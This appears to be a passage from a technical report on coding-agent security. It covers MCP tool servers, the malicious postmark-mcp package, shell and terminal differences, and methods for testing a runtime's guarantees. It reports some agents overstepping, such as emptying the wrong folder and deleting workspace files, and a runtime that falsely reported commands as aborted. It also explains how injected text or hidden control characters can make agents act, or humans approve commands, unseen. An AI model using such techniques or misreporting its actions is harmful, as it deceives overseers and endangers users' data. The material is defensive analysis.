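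The practical defence is to limit what a steered model can do. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three things an agent must have for an attacker to steal data this way: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them from a session blocks the theft. The Model Context Protocol maintainers explain that the risk depends on the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. A tool that searches email may be harmless alone but dangerous in the same session as one that posts to the web. A coding agent with an unrestricted shell already has a way to send data out, so it also helps to limit shell commands to a strict list of network hosts.

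Some research systems enforce this kind of separation. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* describes two, CaMeL and FIDES, which label each tool's reply, mainly by the tool and the inputs it received. They then block the reply from reaching any tool not cleared for that label. A simpler measure is to mark outside text as data when passing it to the model. Joshi includes this among the rules for a runtime, though Joshi's own runtime did not follow it. Such marking probably makes the model less likely to follow an injection, but can't prevent it from doing so.

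A server can also misuse the data or credentials that the user gives it. The NSA reports that users of the GitHub server let it act for them in all their public and private repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could therefore read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. A token that can only read one repository would prevent this.

The Model Context Protocol security guidance adds that a server must not accept a token issued for a different service. Otherwise, someone who stole a token for one service could use it through another, and that service's logs could show the wrong party as the source of the requests.

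Restricting a server's access also has limits, because the server needs some data to do its job. An email server has to receive the emails it sends, and one malicious package exploited only that access.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. It had published an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company put a copy of the server on npm under the name `postmark-mcp`.

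The security company Koi found that the package worked normally through version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation and that it had stolen users' emails. OSV's public vulnerability record *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), based on a report from Google's open source security team, lists the same version and method.

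ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16, the first malicious one, to 17 September. If both dates are right, all the harmless versions came out within about two days, so a high version number is poor evidence of a track record. Koi, by contrast, describes a tool that had earned its users' trust, and warns that such a package can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious.

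Nobody knows how many emails the developer received. Koi, which sells a product that blocks such packages, estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were leaking from about 300 organisations. It calls this a guess, based on 1,500 downloads a week and the assumption that a fifth of them were in active use. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but that did not remove copies already installed.

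Most of the controls in this report would not have stopped the theft. A sandbox that let the server contact only Postmark would probably have let the extra recipient through, since it was part of an ordinary email. An approval request would have shown the email as the model wrote it, without the extra recipient, because the server added that afterwards. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, since nobody had tricked the model. A narrower token would have helped only if Postmark could use it to refuse unexpected recipients.

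Users could have avoided the package by checking Postmark's own documentation, which did not list it. Those with an earlier version would have been safe if they had not updated.

### Changes after approval

When a user approves a server, they are judging the code and tool definitions it has at that moment. The specification allows a server's list of tools to change, and recommends only that the server notify runtimes that have asked for updates. The NSA warns that a connected server can often gain new capabilities without anyone approving them. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use.

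*SchemaCaps* (2026) examines what deployed MCP software does when an approved tool starts to accept a wider range of inputs. For example, a search tool that took only a query might begin to accept an address to send the results to. None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined asked for approval again. VS Code identifies a tool by its name, so an existing approval still applies after the change. According to its documentation, Claude Code loads the new definition and also matches permission rules by tool name.

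Servers change often. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry:

- 51.1 percent changed their description, packages or network address at some point.
- 40.6 percent made a silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the description or destination changed.
- 4.2 percent, or 370 servers, moved their network address to a different host while keeping their name.

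Many of these changes are probably innocent, since a rewritten description counts as a silent change and a new host may only mean a new hosting company. The registry does not record tool definitions, so Kraishan could not measure how often the tools changed.

The usual defence is pinning, which means recording exactly what the user approved and refusing or reviewing anything different. Its effect depends on what the user pins.

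| What the user pins | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The package's version number | Automatic updates to the server | New versions of the packages it depends on |
| A hash of the server and all its dependencies | Any change to that code | Harmful code that was there from the start, or that the server downloads later |
| The publisher's signing key | Releases signed by anyone else | A harmful release signed by the publisher |
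| The tool definitions | Changed descriptions or inputs | New code behind the same definitions |

A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. A matching hash shows that the code is unchanged, but not that it is safe. Someone who first installed `postmark-mcp` at version 1.0.16 and pinned it would have kept the malicious version. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* makes the same point about signatures, which prove where a release came from but don't guarantee what it does with data.

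A package's version number does not determine which code will run, because the versions of its dependencies can vary. Microsoft describes an attack in which version 1.13.1 of the npm package `mastra` added a dependency, `easy-day-js`, and accepted a range of versions of it. npm resolved the dependency to a malicious version within that range. A lock file determines which code will run by recording the exact version and hash of every dependency.

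With a remote server, the user can pin the tool definitions but not the server's code. Even a local scanner can miss changes to the definitions. Version 0.4.2 of mcp-scan hashes only each tool's description, so it gave no warning when a tool's inputs changed but its description didn't.

Pinning also gives users more requests to approve. *SchemaCaps* counts 2,004 new approval requests if a runtime pins whole definitions, 807 of them for changes to a title or description alone. Pinning only the inputs reduces the total to 1,197. The paper's own method produces fewer, because it lets a tool narrow its inputs without a new approval. However, it ignores descriptions, so a server could replace a harmless description with a hostile one without the runtime asking the user. For a server from an unknown publisher, checking descriptions matters more than reducing the number of requests.

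A pinned server receives no security fixes until someone updates it, so teams that pin servers need someone to review new releases and decide when to upgrade.

### Servers that arrive with a project

A user can also acquire a tool server without choosing one. A repository can contain a settings file, such as `.mcp.json` for Claude Code, that names servers and the commands that start them. Opening a stranger's project could then run those commands. Joshi's rule is that such files should grant nothing until the user decides to trust them.

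Runtimes apply this rule through folder trust, in which the user marks a project as trusted. Anthropic states that Claude Code also requires a trust check for each new MCP server. Claude Code normally turns off both checks when it runs non-interactively with the `-p` option. An automated job that runs on newly cloned repositories needs a container or virtual machine, because nobody will be asked whether to trust those repositories.

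The agent itself could add a server for the next session by editing a settings file. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks writes to `.mcp.json` in the project's main folder. Other settings locations remain writable unless the user blocks writes to them, and a server added there could run outside the sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code normally.

Links that install a server with one click pose a similar problem. A Model Context Protocol proposal explains that some runtimes ran the command in such a link without showing it to the user. The security guidance now requires runtimes that offer this feature to show the full command and get explicit approval before running it. Users can then spot a suspicious command, but an ordinary install command doesn't reveal whether the package is malicious.

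### How common faulty servers are

Three studies give a rough picture of public servers. Hasan and colleagues analysed the code of 1,899 open-source servers in 2025; *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises their study. Kraishan scanned every server in the public registry that had usable source code in August 2026. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports live tests of servers on the internet in July 2026.

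| Study | Servers tested | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 | 7.2% had general vulnerabilities, and 5.5% showed tool poisoning |
| Kraishan | 14,353 | 11.1% had a high-severity finding, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 | 68 reportable vulnerabilities; 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth |

These figures mostly describe careless servers, not malicious ones. The most common problem in Kraishan's scan was servers accepting network connections without checking who was calling. A server without OAuth, a standard way to grant a program limited access to an account, may use another method or offer only public data. More worryingly, *Exposed by Design* found 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls. But 41.6 percent of the servers it confirmed disappeared within three days, so many may have been short-lived experiments.

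Automated scanning is also error-prone. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, and only 165 were real. For command injection, where a caller's input can run as a command, only 7 of 42 findings were real. The hand check did not include tool poisoning, so the census gives little evidence of how many tool descriptions are hostile. A clean scan is weak evidence that a server is safe. So is popularity, since Kraishan found no meaningful correlation between a project's GitHub stars and its number of findings.

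The possible damage from a malicious server is growing. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, in which the share of tool use that directly changes something outside the model rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026.

Most of the evidence on how well models resist hostile text comes from injections outside tool descriptions. In the recorded sessions that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, attackers had planted instructions in the data that tools returned, and the attackers achieved their goal in 47 of 949 runs (5 percent). The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, and newer Claude models did much better in the Trajectory Labs tests described earlier.

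*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In each of its 155 cases, the user's request was harmless but the skill or its supporting files were not, and a program checked the resulting files for signs of unsafe behaviour. The attacks worked consistently across several command-line agents and models. Agents read both skills and tool descriptions as guidance for their work, so a low injection rate from web pages or tool results may not carry over to tool descriptions.

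### Adding a server, step by step

Suppose a developer wants an agent to read bug reports on GitHub and suggest fixes for a private project. The choices below are in the order the developer would face them.

1. Decide whether the agent needs a server. A command-line program inside the existing sandbox may do the same job. The remaining risk is whatever that program's credentials and permitted hosts allow.
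2. If it does need one, use the server that the service itself publishes, and find it through the service's own documentation. This avoids impersonators such as `postmark-mcp`. A genuine publisher can still make mistakes or lose control of its account, and Anthropic states that it does not security-audit any MCP server, including those in its own directory.
3. Read the tool descriptions and, if possible, the code. Then pin the release, its dependencies and the tool definitions. The developer may still have missed something harmful, and now has to install security fixes deliberately.
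4. Run the server in a sandbox or container that can reach only the folders and hosts it needs. It can still misuse the data and credentials it receives, through the hosts it is allowed to contact.
5. Give it a token that can only read the one repository. It can no longer change anything on GitHub or read other private projects, but it could still leak this one.
6. Connect it only in sessions that need it, remove other tools that can send data out, and require approval for any that remain. A bug report could still contain an injection that leads the agent to write a harmful fix, so the developer has to review the code before running it outside the sandbox.

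The developer cannot pin a remote server's code or isolate its process. Protection depends mainly on the token and on what else the session contains, so the NSA advises preferring a local server for private data.

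## Handling differences between shells and terminals

A team can choose its tool servers, but it usually has to work with the shells and terminals its developers already have. A shell interprets commands by splitting the text into words, replacing variables with their values and starting other programs. A terminal carries keystrokes to those programs and displays what they print. On a Mac, for example, the Terminal app draws the window and the zsh shell runs inside it.

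A coding agent's runtime passes the model's commands to a shell, often with no terminal attached, and uses the developer's terminal to show the conversation and ask for approval. If the shell doesn't interpret a command as intended, the command may change the wrong files. If the terminal doesn't display the whole command, the developer may approve parts of it they never saw.

### One command in five shells

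Coding agents mostly run commands in bash on Linux, zsh on macOS, and cmd.exe, Windows PowerShell 5.1 or PowerShell 7 on Windows. Windows PowerShell 5.1 comes with the system, but people install PowerShell 7 separately. The comparison below draws mainly on GNU's *3.5.8 Filename Expansion* for bash, the Zsh manual, Microsoft's *about_Parsing* for PowerShell, and Microsoft's *cmd*. The PowerShell columns describe its behavior on Windows.

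| | bash | zsh | Windows PowerShell 5.1 | PowerShell 7 | cmd.exe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | Single quotes keep text literal; double quotes allow variables | As bash | As bash, but can lose quotes inside an argument | Since 7.3, keeps inner quotes for most programs | Only double quotes group words |
| Environment variable | `$NAME`; splits an unquoted value at spaces | `$NAME`; keeps the value whole | `$env:NAME` | `$env:NAME` | `%NAME%` |
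| Unquoted `~` | Home directory | Home directory | Home directory in PowerShell's own commands, literal in other programs | Since 7.6, home directory in both | Literal |
| Pattern with no match | Stays as typed | Error | Depends on the command | Depends on the command | Depends on the command |
| `first && second` | Runs `second` if `first` succeeds | As bash | Syntax error | As bash | As bash |
| Record of success | `$?`, a number | `$?`, a number | `$?`, true or false, and `$LASTEXITCODE` | As 5.1 | `%ERRORLEVEL%` |

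Suppose a model wants a folder for test reports and sends this command, but nobody has set the variable `OUT`:

```
mkdir "$OUT/test results"
```

All five shells accept the text, but they don't all create the same folder.

| Shell | With the quotation marks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| bash | Tries to create `/test results` at the top of the filesystem, where an ordinary user normally lacks permission | Tries to create two folders, `/test` and, in the current folder, `results` |
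| zsh | As bash | As bash |
| Windows PowerShell 5.1 | Creates `test results` at the top of the current drive, if the user may write there | Error, because `mkdir` here takes one path |
| PowerShell 7 on Windows | As 5.1 | As 5.1 |
| cmd.exe | Creates a folder literally named `$OUT` in the current folder, with `test results` inside it | Error, because it treats `/test` as an option |

With the quotation marks, all three Windows shells can create the folder in the wrong place and still report success. Setting `OUT` as an environment variable would fix the command in bash and zsh, but not in PowerShell, where `$OUT` refers to one of the shell's own variables. For cmd.exe, the model should have written `%OUT%`. If `OUT` is unset, cmd.exe leaves `%OUT%` unchanged in a command passed to it directly but removes it in a batch file.

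An empty folder in the wrong place is harmless, but the same mistake in a command that deletes or overwrites files might not be. In Bash and zsh, `set -u` makes using an unset variable an error. PowerShell's strict mode does the same, and from version 2.0 of its rules it also covers variables inside quotation marks. Cmd.exe has no equivalent.

Bash and zsh also differ when the variable has a value. If `OUT` contains `test results`, then `mkdir $OUT` creates two folders in bash and one in zsh. Zsh's *Chapter 3* explains that most related shells split such a value, while zsh keeps it whole unless the user asks for the older behaviour. The Wooledge wiki's *Word Splitting* gives an example in which a variable containing "This is a variable" becomes four arguments.

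PowerShell 5.1 can split text that the model has quoted correctly. For example, when the model runs `git commit -m 'Fix "log in" page'`, Git should receive the whole message as one argument, but PowerShell 5.1 doesn't protect the inner quotation marks, so Git receives `Fix log` as the message and `in page` as the name of a file. Since version 7.3, PowerShell passes such a message correctly to most programs, but it still uses the old method for cmd.exe and for files ending in `.cmd` or `.bat`, which many developer tools use on Windows.

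Filename patterns cause a more visible failure. The command `pip install requests[socks]` installs a Python package with an optional extra, but the brackets also form a filename pattern. If no file matches, bash leaves the text unchanged, as POSIX requires according to *glob(7)*. Zsh instead reports an error and doesn't run the command. A model that writes the command for bash may not identify why it failed in zsh.

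The meaning of a tilde depends on the shell and sometimes on its version. Bash and zsh expand an unquoted tilde for every program, as in the December deletion. PowerShell's own commands treat a tilde at the start of a path as the home directory even inside quotation marks. On Windows, PowerShell used to pass the character unchanged to other programs, but Microsoft's *Announcing PowerShell 7.6 (LTS) GA Release* (2026) lists expansion for those programs as a standard feature. Microsoft's *Using Experimental Features in PowerShell* shows that `cmd.exe /c echo ~` prints a tilde with the feature off and the home directory's path with it on. An upgrade can therefore change which folder a command acts on, so a command checker needs the shell's version as well as its name.

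### Chaining and exit status

Models often join commands with `&&`. According to Microsoft's *about_Pipeline_Chain_Operators*, PowerShell has supported the operator since version 7. In 5.1 it is a syntax error, so neither command runs.

That failure is safe, but the usual correction, a semicolon, may not be. A semicolon works in 5.1 but runs the second command even if the first fails. If a model uses one to enter a build folder and then empty the current folder, and the build folder does not exist, the shell empties whatever folder it was already in. A closer substitute is `first; if ($?) { second }`, which runs the second command only if the first succeeded.

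In cmd.exe, a semicolon separates a command's parameters, according to Microsoft's *Command shell overview*, so `mkdir out; dir` creates two folders, `out` and `dir`, instead of creating one and listing the files. A single `&` runs commands one after another in cmd.exe, but in bash it runs the first in the background. The Bash Reference Manual's *Lists of Commands* gives the status of a background command as 0, meaning success. An agent that runs `npm test &` in bash can therefore receive a success code before the tests have finished.

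Pipelines can hide a failure. Agents often shorten long output with a command such as `npm test | tail -n 20`, which prints the last 20 lines. By default, bash and zsh report the status of the last program in the pipeline, in this case `tail`, which normally succeeds even if every test fails. Both shells have a `pipefail` option that reports the failure.

PowerShell stores whether its last operation succeeded in `$?` and the exit code of the last external program in `$LASTEXITCODE`. If one of PowerShell's own commands fails, `$LASTEXITCODE` may still contain a zero from an earlier program, and a runtime that reads only this value would report success.

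### How runtimes choose a shell

To choose a shell, a runtime may read the `SHELL` variable, search the machine for known shells or follow the user's terminal settings. It then has to tell the model which shell it chose. A mistake at either step leaves the model writing commands for the wrong shell.

In a March 2026 version of Cursor, a user made cmd.exe the default terminal, but the model still sometimes wrote PowerShell commands, which then failed. In *Agent/Model Tries Using PowerShell Commands when Cmd is the Default Terminal*, Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and explained that shell detection on Windows "defaults to PowerShell no matter what terminal profile you've set". They suggested a standing instruction telling the model to use cmd.exe syntax, which makes the right syntax more likely but doesn't fix the detection.

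Another Windows user started Cursor's command-line agent from PowerShell and asked for the date and time. The agent tried six commands, including ones for PowerShell, Python and Node. Each returned status 0 after 0 milliseconds with no output. In *Shell commands in Agent mode are not returning output*, Cursor's staff blamed a copy of `bash.exe` that belongs to WSL, which the agent was apparently choosing instead of PowerShell. The user renamed both copies of the file, but the fault remained in a newer version. The staff described the detection problem as known, but it may not have been the only cause here, or a cause at all.

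A shell's name can be too vague if it leaves out the version. In the feature request *Agents should detect shell type and prefer editor tools over terminal*, a Cursor user running PowerShell 7 reports that the prompt identifies the shell only as `powershell`, and that agents keep starting version 5.1 inside version 7. The older version then adds a byte-order mark, a few invisible bytes at the start of a text file, which breaks some programs. The user also reports that Cursor's allow list checks the start of each submitted line, so a PowerShell line that sets a variable never matches, and one short loop can require six or more approvals.

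Docker's *Shell Tool* describes a more precise approach, in which the agent runtime gives the model the names of the operating system and the shell, distinguishing Windows PowerShell from PowerShell 7. For Windows PowerShell 5.1, it also warns that `&&` is a syntax error and lists replacements for common Unix commands. It advises chaining commands with a semicolon but doesn't mention that the second command then runs even if the first fails.

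Docker's runtime also recognises some errors caused by the wrong syntax and adds a correction to the command's output. The correction is worth repeating because models don't always retain it. In *The antigravity custom powershell causes the agent to make all sorts of errors*, a user of Google's Antigravity describes an agent that runs a bash command in PowerShell, fails, fixes the command, and soon makes the same mistake again.

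On 30 March 2026, *feat(windows): add first-class pwsh/powershell support* (Hona, 2026) changed OpenCode's first choice of shell on Windows from Git Bash, a version of bash that comes with Git, to PowerShell. The new default suits most Windows machines better, but one user replied that their team's agent automation relied on bash scripts and had stopped working. Hona told them to set the `SHELL` variable to the path of Git Bash.

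Hona also had to change OpenCode's permission checks, because a parser for bash can't reliably find file paths in PowerShell. Before the change, the code turned the pattern `C:\*`, which covers everything at the top of the drive, into the project folder, so a check could have treated a command about the whole drive as one about the project. Git Bash maps paths such as `/tmp` to Windows folders, so OpenCode now uses the selected shell to find where they lead.

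### Start-up files and working directories

Before a shell runs the agent's command, it may run other commands from start-up files. According to the Bash Reference Manual's *Bash Startup Files*, a login shell runs `/etc/profile` and then the first of three possible files in the home directory. Before running a script, bash runs any file named in the `BASH_ENV` variable, according to the copy of the bash manual at LUGONS. Cmd.exe runs the AutoRun commands in the Windows registry unless the runtime starts it with `/d`. PowerShell loads a profile unless the runtime starts it with `-NoProfile`.

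A shell's start-up file can change which program a name refers to, print text that the runtime misinterprets, or wait for input that never arrives. Any guarantee that depends on the text of a shell command therefore also depends on trusting these files.

Developers often use shell startup files to select a version of Python or Node, so if the runtime skips them, `npm test` may fail or run under the wrong version. One compromise is to load the files once when the session starts, save the resulting variables, and give every command the same ones. The developer can then inspect the values that the agent's commands will inherit.

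Profiles can also behave differently for an agent than for a person. The bash manual that Arch Linux publishes defines a shell as interactive if, among other conditions, its input and error output both connect to terminals. Many profiles skip part of their setup when the shell isn't interactive. A command that works when the developer types it may therefore fail when the agent runs it in a non-interactive shell.

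Runtimes also differ in what they keep between commands. Docker's runtime starts a fresh shell for each call, so `cd build` has no effect on the next call, and the model has to pass the folder as a separate argument. A runtime that keeps one shell open preserves the change but can lose track of the current folder, as when an interruption led Claude Code to empty the wrong one.

Symbolic links make it harder for a runtime to track the current folder. In the Zsh manual's example, `/foo/bar` is a link to `/alt/rod`. By default, `cd /foo/bar/..` leads to `/foo`, but with the `CHASE_DOTS` option on, it leads to `/alt`. A runtime that works out the current folder from the text of past commands can therefore be wrong. It is safer to supply a full path with every call and stop if that folder no longer exists.

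### When an agent cannot see the result

Many commands, such as `mkdir` and `cp`, print nothing when they succeed. If a runtime reports status 0 and no output, the command may have worked, or the runtime may have lost the output or failed to start the command. The Cursor agent that asked for the time could recognise the fault because a clock command has to print something, and it told the user that it couldn't determine the exact time. After a file copy or a database update, the same empty result would have looked like success.

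Several Cursor users reported missing output in December 2025. In *Cursor version 2.1.39 has terminal bug*, Cursor's staff confirmed that a new version of the agent's terminal sometimes lost error messages or mixed them with ordinary output. One user's agent ran a Python script to search a data file and received no output. It then tried several other versions, including some that saved the results to a file.

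When the user pasted these commands into an ordinary terminal, PowerShell rejected two of them with syntax errors. The missing output may therefore have hidden a simple mistake that the agent could have corrected if it had received the error.

The user also posted a troubleshooting log, apparently written by an AI assistant. It describes stopping every Cursor process and deleting the files that stored the state of Cursor's workspaces. The log ends before it is clear whether this helped. One missing message had therefore led to much riskier actions than the original search.

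Repeating a search is harmless, but repeating a command that adds a line to a file or sends an email will add the line or send the email twice if the first attempt succeeded. The agent has to check whether it did before trying again. It can often do this with a built-in tool that does not depend on the shell, such as one that reads the file.

Commands can also hang. The report *Windows*, about Cursor in April 2026, describes simple commands that never seemed to finish when the agent ran them but worked in a terminal the user had opened. Cursor's staff called this a known class of problems and mentioned shells that hang at start-up, profiles that don't load, and text encodings on non-English systems.

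A command may be waiting for a person's input. By default, Docker's runtime gives commands no terminal of their own, so one that uses `sudo` to gain administrator rights can't prompt for the password. It waits until the time limit, normally 30 seconds. Docker offers a separate password prompt for this on Unix systems. In general, a timeout doesn't show what a command changed before it stopped.

A runtime can distinguish most of these cases more easily if it has the shell print a random marker and the exit status after each command. If the marker arrives, the shell finished the command line, and an empty result probably means the command printed nothing. If the marker doesn't arrive, the runtime should report the result as unknown and tell the model to check the files before retrying.

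A runtime should also avoid retrying commands automatically. Docker can let a code editor run commands on its behalf, but if the editor fails, Docker does not run the command itself. This prevents the command from running twice when the editor ran it but the reply was lost.

### How a runtime finds out what a terminal supports

Before the runtime draws colours, menus or a moving progress indicator in its own interface, it has to find out whether the terminal supports them. It can check environment variables, look in a terminal database, or query the terminal itself.

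AtomCode, an open-source coding agent, decides which terminal features to use by checking environment variables and whether its output goes to a terminal. If the output goes elsewhere, or if `TERM` is set to `dumb`, AtomCode turns off colours, animation and the reading of individual keys. On Windows, it looks for `WT_SESSION`, which Windows Terminal sets, and `TERM_PROGRAM`, which VS Code and some other programs set. If it finds neither, it assumes an older console whose font lacks certain symbols, and shows the prompt as `>` instead of `❯`. Both prompts take up two columns, so the layout stays the same.

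These variables can be misleading because programs inherit them. An old console window opened from VS Code may still have `TERM_PROGRAM` set, so AtomCode would treat it as modern. The screen would probably show a few empty boxes, which the user can correct by setting another variable.

AtomCode assumes that every terminal except a `dumb` one supports bracketed paste, in which the terminal marks where pasted text begins and ends. If a terminal lacks this feature, the runtime can't distinguish a line break in pasted text from a press of the Enter key, and it might submit a message before the user has finished it.

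Unix systems also have a terminal database called terminfo. A program looks up the value of `TERM`, such as `xterm-256color`, to find the terminal's features and the control sequences that use them. Control sequences are characters that the terminal acts on instead of displaying. The database is more detailed than a few variables, but it relies on `TERM` being correct, and a remote server may have no entry for a new terminal.

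The runtime can query the terminal directly by sending it a control sequence. For example, it can request the cursor position, and the terminal sends back the row and column. The reply arrives on the same input stream as the user's keystrokes, so the runtime has to separate replies from keystrokes.

This can go wrong if the reply is late, missing or easy to misread:

- Over a slow remote connection, the reply may arrive after the runtime has stopped waiting. The numbers can then appear in the user's next message. If an approval menu accepts a single digit as an answer, a digit from the reply could even select one.
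- Some terminals do not support a given query and never reply. A runtime without a time limit then hangs at start-up. A common solution is to send a second query that almost every terminal answers. Terminals normally answer in order, so if only the second reply arrives, the terminal doesn't support the first query.
- Replies begin with the same character that the Escape key sends. A runtime that reads this character alone may conclude that the user pressed Escape. Some complete replies are ambiguous too. In the terminal program xterm, Shift+F3 sends the same characters as a report that the cursor is in row 1, column 2.

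Text from outside the runtime can also trigger a query. If a runtime displays an unfiltered file that contains a query, the terminal's reply arrives as if the user had typed it. A runtime should therefore remove control sequences from files and tool results before displaying them. It should also discard any input that arrived before an approval request appeared, and never count unrecognized input as approval.

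### What a person sees in an approval request

Control characters in a command can make the text on the screen differ from what the shell receives. A carriage return moves the cursor to the start of the line, so later text can cover earlier text. Other control sequences erase text or print it in the same colour as the background. Some Unicode characters change the direction of the text around them, and others have no width. The model might copy such characters from a web page or a bug report without any sign that something is wrong.

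A developer could then read the whole request carefully and still approve a command they had not seen. This differs from approval fatigue, because paying more attention would not help.

The runtime can prevent control characters from changing how a command appears, because it has the exact command before it displays anything. It can replace each control character with a visible code, such as `\r` for a carriage return, and do the same for invisible characters and those that change text direction. Zsh does something similar when a user edits a command. By default, it displays zero-width characters separately, with special mark-up, because not all terminals combine them correctly with other characters. A stricter runtime could refuse any command that contains control characters other than tabs and line breaks, since few ordinary commands need any others.

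The runtime can guarantee that no control character in a command reaches the terminal during any approval request, provided that its filter works. The runtime must also run the same string that it displayed, and let the user scroll through a long command instead of cutting out the middle. The filter does not cover letters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". The runtime can mark unusual letters in program names and paths, but they will still be hard to tell apart in some fonts.

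Docker's runtime labels destructive commands by how much damage they could do (low, medium or high) and shows the label as a coloured badge. Some users turn colours off, and some terminals don't support them, so a runtime has to show the level of risk in words as well.

### What a runtime can fix

A runtime can remove many of these uncertainties by making fewer assumptions about the machine.

| Measure | What it fixes | What remains uncertain |
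|---|---|---|
| Start one shell from its full path and check its version | Which program interprets the command | Whether the machine has that shell |
| Pass arguments as a list, without a shell | On Linux and macOS, the exact arguments the program receives | On Windows, how the program splits its command line |
| Skip start-up files and set the environment directly | Which variables and command names each shell starts with | Whether the project needs something from the developer's profile |
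| Give a full folder path with each call | Where the command starts | Where the command goes afterwards |
| Treat unset variables and failed pipelines as errors | Some mistakes that would otherwise look like success | Programs that report success wrongly |
| Print a marker after each command | Whether the shell finished the command line | What an unfinished command changed |
| Use plain text unless the terminal clearly supports more | Most display faults | How fonts and remote connections behave |

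If the chosen shell is missing, the runtime should stop and report an error. Switching to another shell would run the command in a different language from the one the model wrote it in and the command checker was set up for. A team with bash scripts may reasonably choose Git Bash on Windows, as long as the checker and the prompt are both set up for it.

Passing arguments as a list helps most on Linux and macOS. argx's *Argument passing in C* explains that programs on these systems receive their arguments already separated. This is why ShellPlan, described earlier, can control exactly what `grep` or `sort` receives. Windows programs traditionally receive a single line of text and split it themselves. Even if a runtime starts with a list, something has to join the items into one line, and two programs may then split that line differently.

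Microsoft lists five conditions that must all hold for `cmd /c` to keep the quotation marks around a command. If one of them fails and the command begins with a quotation mark, cmd.exe removes that mark and the closing one. A runtime that has to use cmd.exe should therefore test its quoting on file names that contain spaces and special characters.

A vendor can test the shells and terminals it supports, but not every profile, search path and remote connection that users will combine with them, so any guarantee about shell commands should list the shells, versions and operating systems it covers. On other machines, the runtime can require the user's approval before every shell command and edit files only with its built-in tools, which use exact paths and don't depend on how a shell treats quotation marks.

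## Testing a claimed guarantee

No number of passed tests can prove a guarantee, but testing is still the main way for anyone outside the vendor to check one. Much of the work is making sure the tests would fail if the protection were broken.

### Write the claim so that a test can fail

Joshi gives a detailed example of how to do this for a whole runtime. While building a desktop coding agent called Crewroom, Joshi wrote down 30 decisions that such a program requires, such as what the Stop button does and when a command may run without approval. Each decision has an invariant, a statement that should be true in every run, and most invariants have several clauses that a test can check separately. For the Stop button, one clause is that no tool starts after the runtime accepts the stop, and another is that the model later receives only true information about what happened.

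Each of the 83 clauses has one of three tags:

- **Tested** (56 clauses): a test or live check existed and passed when Joshi recorded the evidence.
- **Believed** (12): Joshi reasoned that the clause holds, saw it hold once, or tested only parts of it.
- **Open** (15): the question is unresolved, or Joshi found the clause false and has not fixed it.

A vendor's promise can take the same form. "The agent can't damage files outside the project" is too vague to test, but a tester could check this version:

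> On Ubuntu 24.04, with the named release and the attached settings, shell commands that the model requests, and any processes they start, do not create, change, rename or delete any file outside the workspace and the temporary folder. This holds even after the runtime reports that the command has ended.

The last sentence guards against a fault that Joshi found in Crewroom. In three runs out of three, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running to completion. In another run, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but it too finished.

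### List the routes and try each one

The tester next lists every route by which the effect could happen. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) identifies 15 routes from an agent's decision to its effect, including the runtime's own file tools, child processes, background processes that outlive the call, scheduled jobs, other services on the same machine, tool servers and helper agents. The claim above covers only shell commands, but a shell command can start a background process, schedule a job or contact a local service, so the tester has to try all three.

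A control's place in the system doesn't settle which routes it covers. Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 fixed actions and compared each control's log with a separate record from the kernel. When they combined permission checks in the runtime with a gateway in front of the tool servers, eight of the 15 actions took effect without any policy check. ActPlane, which works inside the kernel, could in principle cover nearly every route, but it checked only seven actions because it had no hooks for the others. The actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the conclusions about the other 11 rest on analysis of the designs.

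A list of routes also goes out of date when the product changes. Joshi addresses this with a test that reads the runtime's own register of tools, commands and settings, and fails if any entry has no declared outcome. Adding a new tool therefore makes the test fail until someone declares an outcome for it.

The attempts should run on a disposable virtual machine with no real credentials, because they will do real damage if a protection fails. The tester puts marker files inside and outside the workspace and saves a hash of each. A script should replace the model and return the chosen tool calls, because a cautious model can make the runtime look safer than it is. In Li's live tests of coding agents with one DeepSeek model, 12 of 46 attempts had no forbidden effect, and in nine of those 12 the model never ran a command.

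After each attempt, the tester checks the marker files directly instead of relying on the runtime's report. It also helps to wait and check again, because in 15 of 88 non-interactive runs of Crewroom, processes that its tools had started were still running one second after the program exited.

### Turn off each protection in turn

A test can pass even when the protection it checks is broken. If the marker file is in a folder that the user can't write to, the file will stay unchanged whether or not the sandbox works. The tester should turn off the sandbox and repeat the attempt. The file should now change, and the test should fail. If it still passes, the attempt never worked or something else blocked it. When two protections overlap, such as a command checker and a sandbox, the tester has to test each one with the other off, since one could be broken while the other still blocks the attempt.

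Checking before each run that the protections are on is also worthwhile. Toyoda and colleagues begin measuring only after the control has blocked an action that its policy forbids. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, probe every restriction first and discard the attempt if this check fails. Anthropic's `sandbox-probe` check, described earlier, does this for one restriction.

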